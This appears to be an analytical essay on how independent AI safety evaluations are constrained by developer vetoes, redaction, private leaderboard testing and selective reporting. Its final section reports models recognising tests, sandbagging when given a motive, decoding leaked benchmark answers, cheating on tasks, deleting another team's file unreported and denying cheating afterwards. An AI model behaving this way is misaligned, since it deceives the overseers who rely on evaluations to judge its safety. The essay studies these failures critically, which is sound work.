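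Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Finally, it relies on safeguards such as monitoring to stop most of the remaining harm. It is less confident in these safeguards, rating them "likely" to stop harm from known misalignment but only "somewhat likely" to do so if misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

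METR had only the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". METR therefore analyzed Anthropic's evidence without running new tests to check it.

The outside assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was correct and the risk was low. They reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument based on limited capabilities has to be made again for a more capable successor, whereas good safeguards might protect against that successor too.

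METR was much harsher about the quality of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. If a method would probably return "low" whether the risk was low or moderately high, that result is little evidence of which is true. METR's agreement with the conclusion therefore does not support the method.

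Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

That could happen even if Anthropic had a good security reason for every cut. Suppose a hypothetical report describes ten incidents, of which the monitoring caught six and missed four. The company removes three of the misses because they would show an attacker how to avoid detection. Insiders see that the monitoring caught 60 percent of the incidents, while the public sees that it caught six of seven, or 86 percent. Redaction for security will tend to make a safeguard look better than it is, because the safeguard's failures are the examples most worth hiding from attackers, though they are also the ones an assessor most needs. Whatever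 the motive, Anthropic's control over the records demonstrably affected the public evidence in this case.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but there is no sign that this affected METR's verdict. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review's criticism was published. Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes to wording, clarity and one point of method, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

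Publishing a critical review is evidence that a developer tolerates criticism. Suppose it is equally likely that a developer never vetoes critical reviews or that it vetoes three out of four. One published critical review should raise the probability that it never vetoes them from 50 to 80 percent, and a second should raise it to 94 percent. Anthropic had a second, since METR's review in May had also found its evidence inadequate. But the calculation assumes that no other reviews went unpublished. Both reviews also agreed that the risk was low. A company may tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous, and the public record does not yet include a test of whether a developer would let such a finding be published.

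### Approval, redaction and delay

OpenAI's terms give it similar power. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. An assessor may publish research based on its work if the use is not commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A check for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the developer a reason to contest an interpretation it dislikes.

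Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything the assessor discovers by using them. The definition applies to individual versions of a model, and a version counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed publication date. A finding about a version without safeguards could therefore stay confidential even after the ordinary version is on sale. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, which is enough time for several generations of models, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain secret.

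The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's approval. Unless another clause sets one, the company could delay a report until after a launch without refusing approval. The contract's terms are also confidential, so assessors could not have published these clauses on their own.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gives one example of how OpenAI used its power. Readers asked what was missing from the report. Sato, who works at METR, answered that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, about a week before the launch. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, though it is easier to hold someone to a specific list than to a general assurance.

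On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review predates these new terms, although it came out five days after the announcement.

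The first review with visibly different terms came on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is close to a qualified opinion in financial auditing, because readers learn that information is missing and whether it affects the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

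Anthropic had revised its own threshold for automated AI research since its previous Risk Report, as a developer that writes its own standard can always do. It announced the change near the start of the new report. By contrast, Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of a rating agency's 2007 change to the standard it applied to AAA notes, but found none.

### Differences between public and private accounts

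The November material also shows how a developer's public wording can differ from what it tells an assessor. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two that Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

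The public sentence was true on Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty in one direction, on a question where crossing a round number sounds alarming. The difference is public because METR reported it, under terms that allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information.

Anthropic has also volunteered unflattering facts. In its Risk Report, the company says that it once trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring or restrictions. Commenting on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) credits the company for such disclosures, provided it has not silently left out the worst, which only someone with access to the full record could check.

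METR let each AI developer withdraw quietly from its pilot assessment in early 2026. Four companies completed it, and if a fifth had joined and then left, outsiders would not have found out. METR also let the companies redact material and read a draft, and acknowledged that its working relationships with them had affected the process. It deliberately published the results in a form that made it hard to compare companies, which Buck regards as a drawback METR had to accept to get developers to share more.

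Evaluators have their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and when, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename. These rules protect the developer's plans and make leaks less likely, but they also hide from outsiders which assessments have begun, as in the hidden case of Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. There is no evidence that a developer has used this secrecy to bury an assessment, but the secrecy would probably hide such evidence.

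### The case for letting developers set limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends developers' discretion over outside assessments. It says assessments should be "fit-for-purpose", with developers bringing in outsiders at the "times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A model far below any dangerous threshold may need only a check of the developer's own work, while one close to a threshold may also justify independent tests. The Forum adds that few organisations can do such work securely and that no technical standards exist for it.

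Some of this is hard to dispute, because evaluators are scarce and three weeks spent on a harmless model can't be spent on a dangerous one. But the developer decides how close its model is to a threshold, which is often what an outsider is supposed to check. METR and Anthropic disagreed on that point in November.

The Forum's report also describes two weaknesses of reviews that rely on documents. Documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice, and reviewers who cannot test the system will miss some ways around the safeguard. Both problems could have affected METR's October review. METR's staff had learned more about how safeguards work in practice from the March attack on Anthropic's monitoring. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research again found several new vulnerabilities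 in three weeks.

Both exercises required an invitation, and cooperation gave METR access that an uninvited critic could not have had. METR staff have said in the past that developers' willingness to share access limited their work more than their own capacity did. But access is not enough. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

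The security concerns are also real. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its cybersecurity testers, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated test, which let models reach the public internet. A misconfiguration also caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, which happened in tests built by a single outside partner. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These cases support strict rules about where a powerful model may run and who may hold its secrets, but not a developer's veto over an assessor's conclusions. A developer could give up that veto and still keep the right to remove dangerous details, which is roughly what Anthropic does under its new terms with METR.

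### How far evaluators depend on goodwill

Critics doubt that better terms can make an invited evaluator independent. SE Gyges answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees are also based. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

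The point about authority is the strongest. METR can publish its view that the evidence is inadequate, but it cannot make Anthropic produce better evidence or delay a release. The argument from social ties is weaker, because METR published its blunt review of Anthropic's methods a month later. Friendship might still have softened the wording or made the reviewers quicker to accept an answer. To detect that, someone would need to give the same records to reviewers without such ties and compare the results, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

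Buck writes that Redwood Research does not rely much on official relationships with developers, so a company's refusal to work with it would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Redwood is therefore freer to criticise developers than organisations that depend on those relationships, though it would still need an invitation for work like the test of OpenAI's monitoring.

An independent assessor also has to decide how to grade a developer that discloses little. Giving a best guess lets a company with something to hide gain by staying silent, but if the assessor assumes the worst, the company's staff may dismiss the result as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and according to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. A financial auditor in that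 position would disclaim an opinion. Apollo Research did something close to this when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but the developer still released the model.

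## Studies of which AI test scores are published

Readers of METR's or Apollo Research's reports cannot tell how many assessments were never published. Outside researchers made a partial count for one popular test of AI capabilities, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). It began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and ranks AI models by public vote. Developers often cite their place in the ranking when they release a model.

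### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players in games and sports. On Arena's scale, it implies that

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 percent. The calculation uses all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Chance also affects each score, with a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes.

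Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Arena tells the developer each model's score, but the public ranking includes only models that the public can use. A developer can therefore enter several variants of a model, which may differ in training data or settings, and release the one with the highest score. This resembles ratings shopping, except that the developer tries different products instead of different assessors.

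### Counting the private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often developers did this. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 contests on Arena and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 64 private models and could not tell who had made another 14. Meta apparently had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

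A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence, and several of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. The count also covers only three months, just before a big launch by Meta. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. But Arena's operator confirmed the basic practice, saying that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as it had many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

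Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but not see their scores, so they don't know whether Meta released the variants that scored best, or how much it gained if it did.

### How much the choice is worth

Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain by simulation. The paper's summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, but the section describing the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. Both figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second implies about 27.

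They also ran two tests on Arena itself in March 2025. In the first, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, each score had a standard deviation of about 11, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable.

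In the second test they entered two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The difference is slightly more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did like the higher-scoring variant more. One pair is too little evidence to estimate how much the scores of a developer's variants usually differ.

The operator, then called LMArena, disputed the simulation. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

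The table below shows how far the highest Arena score should exceed the true average of all the variants. It uses the earlier best-of-n calculation and Singh and colleagues' figure of 6.34 points for the standard deviation due to luck. The last three columns assume that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the researchers use as an example.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they really differ | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
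|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

For 50 identical variants, the calculation gives 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7, because it uses an approximation that is somewhat too high for numbers this small. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how many points luck adds. They disagree mainly about whether the much larger gain from real differences between variants is a distortion.

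LMArena has a good argument that choosing the best of several model variants differs from shopping for a credit rating. A bank sells the same bond whichever agency it picks, but a developer that picks its best variant can give customers a better model. However, the ranking then compares one developer's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt, so a developer whose models are generally better could rank lower because it entered just one. The "best" variant is also only the one that Arena's voters like most, and they may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer.

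Customers also benefit only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, and users were puzzled because the model they had seemed worse than its rank. Meta had entered a version customized to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to Arena.

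LMArena also argued that any bias from luck soon disappears as a released model collects fresh votes. How soon depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, a 14-point bias falls only to about 9 points. If it discards the old votes, the bias disappears at once. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. Fresh votes do not remove the gain from real differences between variants, since voters do prefer the chosen one.

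### Unequal access to the votes

Private testing also gives a developer data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request sent to it. Testing more variants brings in more requests. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each appeared in about 34 percent of the sampled contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent.

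The data is useful because requests recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To test the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, while the version whose training mix was 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The second version did not score higher than the first on a general knowledge test.

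LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons. ArenaHard results have closely matched Arena's rankings in the past, but they might not for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that such training can raise a score on a similar test without making the model generally better. It does not show how many points a developer would gain on Arena, or that any developer trained this way.

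LMArena also complained that the researchers had understated the share of open models. The researchers put fully open-source models at 8.9 percent of the data, while LMArena put open models at 40.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The researchers counted open-weight models separately, and adding them to the open-source models gives 38.6 percent.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. They called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

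According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began on 18 September 2025 to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has collected enough votes after its release. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the official list of retired models had only 47.

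Another rule addresses the problem in the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule was already in the 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

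Arena did not adopt the two main recommendations. Its policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allowed developers to test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. The changes reduce the effect of luck and make it harder to substitute a different model, but a developer can still choose its most popular variant without saying how many it tried.

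Arena also now earns money from companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses reached $100 million in June. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

The arrangement resembles issuer-pays, but public votes determine the scores, and Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data. Developers are also less able to threaten to leave than banks were, because Arena's only direct competitor closed in March 2026. Arena's staff still decide how often models appear and which votes to exclude, but there is no evidence that a payment has affected a model's rank.

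### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

A developer that pays for a test may gain access to the questions and answers. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or could see most of the answers.

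These facts emerged in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to all of them and to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

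Epoch AI had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that "we should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public about funding and access from the start.

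OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them. Epoch AI could still run its own tests, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it contends that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But a developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still try several variants on them and choose the one that does best, as on Arena. The LessWrong post reported second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which usually means checking a model during development.

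The 50 problems with secret solutions give some protection, because a model that had learned the other 250 answers should do noticeably worse on these 50. But with so few problems, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points for a model whose true success rate is 25 percent on both sets. The check could expose a model that had memorized most of the answers, but it would probably miss a small advantage.

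### What developers leave out of release documents

When developers release a model, they usually publish a table of its test scores, often in a document called a model card. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can make a model look good at everything by picking the tasks it does well on. They also warn that benchmark makers could collude with a developer to design a test that suits its model. They support these claims with examples but do not estimate how often either happens.

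An example from this research shows that a test can be unfair even when no developer tries to skew it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, includes only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, and their successes are unrelated. On a test made of questions the first model failed, the first model would score zero and the second would still score 50 percent.

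*GardenBench* (2026) also describes selective publication as common and notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. Selective reporting could explain these differences, but outsiders may also have set up the models less well.

The available counts measure how much AI companies disclose more than which test scores they choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of that fall, and many of the questions don't concern test scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer by measuring how completely published results describe the tests behind them. It notes that a complete report may describe a poor test, and that its collection includes only some of the published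 results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary because inconsistent reports make results hard to reproduce and compare.

None of these methods can detect a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. For a released model, though, outsiders can often run the missing public benchmarks themselves. If developers select favourable benchmarks, their models should compare less well with competitors' models on the benchmarks they omit than on the ones they report. This check would not work for private tests or unreleased variants. Investors could not reproduce a shadow rating this way, because they had no access to the agency's judgement.

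Wohnig and colleagues propose something closer to a supervised exam, in which models run in a controlled environment and answer secret questions that change regularly. This would make it harder to train models on the answers, but developers might still publish only their best scores, because the proposed principles do not require them to publish every score. The paper also cites Moody's as an example of the credible oversight that AI lacks, which is an odd choice given what Moody's later admitted about its ratings before the financial crisis.

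### From capability scores to safety findings

Capability scores help sell models, so a developer usually wants them to be high. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a low score is reassuring, so a developer that wants to look safe has a reason to publish the lowest of several results or to stop testing early. But it might also publish an alarming result to show that it is candid, or to impress customers with its model's abilities. Evidence that developers choose their best capability scores to publish therefore doesn't establish that they bias their safety assessments, or in which direction.

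A developer can easily test dozens of model variants on Arena, but an outside safety assessment can take weeks of specialists' time, and a developer may get only one before release. Developers can repeat their internal safety tests much more easily, and outsiders know little about how often they do.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company discloses information or meets formal measures that do little to make its model safer. It suggests that companies would find it harder to keep disclosing selectively if a model's documentation had to agree with its licence and rules of use. Such a requirement could expose contradictions, but a developer could still leave an unfavourable test out of all three.

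A new leaderboard may provide better evidence. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they misbehave, for example by taking unauthorized actions or falsely reporting that a task is complete. If developers start to advertise their rankings, they will have a commercial reason to choose variants that score well. Researchers could then check whether those variants also behave better on tests that the developers did not use to choose them.

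## Experiments and test reports in which the model affects its own assessment

An AI model can change its own test result without its developer's help. It may recognise a test and behave differently during it, underperform on purpose, or cheat. Developers also use models to grade other models, including closely related ones, and to write and repair the software that runs the tests. A model could bias a result without intending to, and most of the evidence doesn't settle what it intended, if anything. The evidence usually does show whether the behaviour arose unprompted or researchers had instructed or trained the model to behave that way, which matters because only unprompted behaviour is good evidence of how ordinary models act.

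### Recognising a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness, or how well models can recognise a test. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Because the researchers asked the question directly, the result shows that models could tell tests from real use, but not how often they consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

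Counts of unprompted remarks about being tested, like those Charnock and colleagues cite for OpenAI's o3, fill part of that gap. These counts are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Recognition distorts a result only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Then

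misbehaviour rate in tests = m × (1 − r).

If m is 10 percent and r is 80 percent, testers will see misbehaviour in only 2 percent of tests. In 100 independent tests, they would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none, compared with about 1 in 38,000 if the model recognised no tests. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. Assuming that it recognises every test is extreme, but a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot easily rule it out.

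Besides a lack of time, evaluation awareness may explain why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card (the document that reports a model's tests), attributes the lack of meaningful results to the model's high evaluation awareness. The two explanations are compatible, because evaluators need time to develop new tests for a model that recognises the usual ones. The commentary complains that Anthropic treated this as "a procedural footnote". The complaint is fair, since Apollo specialises in deception by models, where it matters most whether a model recognises a test. But the missing assessment isn't evidence that the model was misaligned.

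Anthropic's own case for Opus 4.6 also depended on this point. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. The first claim would offer little reassurance without the second. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* supported the second claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, but this support will weaken as models improve.

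Recognizing a test can also directly raise a model's capability score. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on it after improving its cheating-detection software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new check found 3 more unintended solutions in the single-agent run, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a run with several agents, it found 11. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers removed, and the model still solved 8 of them.

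In a blog post on the correction, Anthropic said that most of these cases involved answers that had leaked onto the web. In two cases, however, the model suspected that it was in a test, worked out which one, and found and decoded the answers. Nobody had prompted it to do this. The effect on the score was tiny, and the cases matter more as evidence of an ability that earlier test designers did not plan for. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a correction that made its model look slightly worse.

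A model can also be misinformed about whether it is in a test. In all four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated in September, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. This makes it hard to infer how Claude would have acted if it had been told the truth.

In the Gujarat trial, auditors could not report honestly only on the readings that would be re-checked, because the re-checks were random. An AI evaluator who wants the same protection has to make tests look like the model's ordinary work, or examine that work itself.

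### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score reassures people. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of multiplication problems correctly when the documents it read gave it a reason to do well, but only 34 percent when they implied that a high score would lead its developer to remove the ability. Nobody told it to underperform, but the researchers had planted the documents that gave it a motive. The experiment shows what a model could do, but provides little evidence of how often models do this in real assessments.

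Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the tests for dangerous abilities that it ran on Opus 4.6. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A researcher then read the grader's responses that reported possible sandbagging or anything sufficiently concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

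How reassuring that is depends on the grader. If it would catch a share s of sandbagged transcripts, finding none in n transcripts rules out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a true rate above about

3 / (n × s).

With 1,000 transcripts and a perfect grader, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the grader catches only a tenth of cases, the limit is 3 percent. The sample also mixed the final model with two partly trained versions and a version trained only to be helpful. If each version supplied a quarter of the transcripts, the limit for the final model would be 1.2 percent even with a perfect grader. *Claude Opus 4.6* also quotes Anthropic's caveat that subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected".

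Anthropic's staff also looked at cases where a score fell a lot between earlier and later versions of the model, and found nothing worrying. For its final assessment of dangerous abilities, Anthropic counted the scores of every version it had tested, including those without safety training. To look harmless under that rule, a model would have to underperform throughout its training, and a version without safety training would have to as well. While a developer that enters several variants on Arena is looking for the most popular one, Anthropic was looking for the most capable one, which in a test for dangerous abilities works against the developer's interest in a reassuring result.

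A low score often has an innocent explanation, which makes sandbagging harder to identify. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* gives the better result as a 427-fold speed-up, far above the test's threshold of 100. An evaluator with only the standard harness would have measured less than half of that speed-up and had no reason to suspect that the model could do better. A rating agency, by contrast, could at least explain which assumptions produced a low grade.

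### Cheating

Cheating usually pushes a score up. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the check on its work without doing the task properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results:

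| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small gaps could be. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If a scenario had only five runs, one instance of cheating in it would raise a model's average by 0.8 points, which is Astra's entire score.

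The rates also cover more than attempts to raise a score. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report this. The agent behaved badly, but it did not falsify a test. The share of runs in which a model corrupted its own assessment is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

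Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and publishes every result, so a developer cannot hide a bad one. The self-funding makes these evaluations resemble unsolicited credit ratings. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, whom it might not want to offend, and it is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. There is no sign so far that this relationship has helped Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's newest public contest.

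The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models cheated on tests without being prompted to. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs of cybersecurity tests per model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, most did not admit to cheating.

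With 475 independent runs, a rate of 12 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. The rates for the three OpenAI models are therefore statistically indistinguishable, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is probably real. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

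AISI attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models and does not think cheating is simply a by-product of greater ability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's results fit this view, because Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. If AISI is right, developers can reduce cheating, but they could also train a model to avoid only the kinds of cheating that testers look for.

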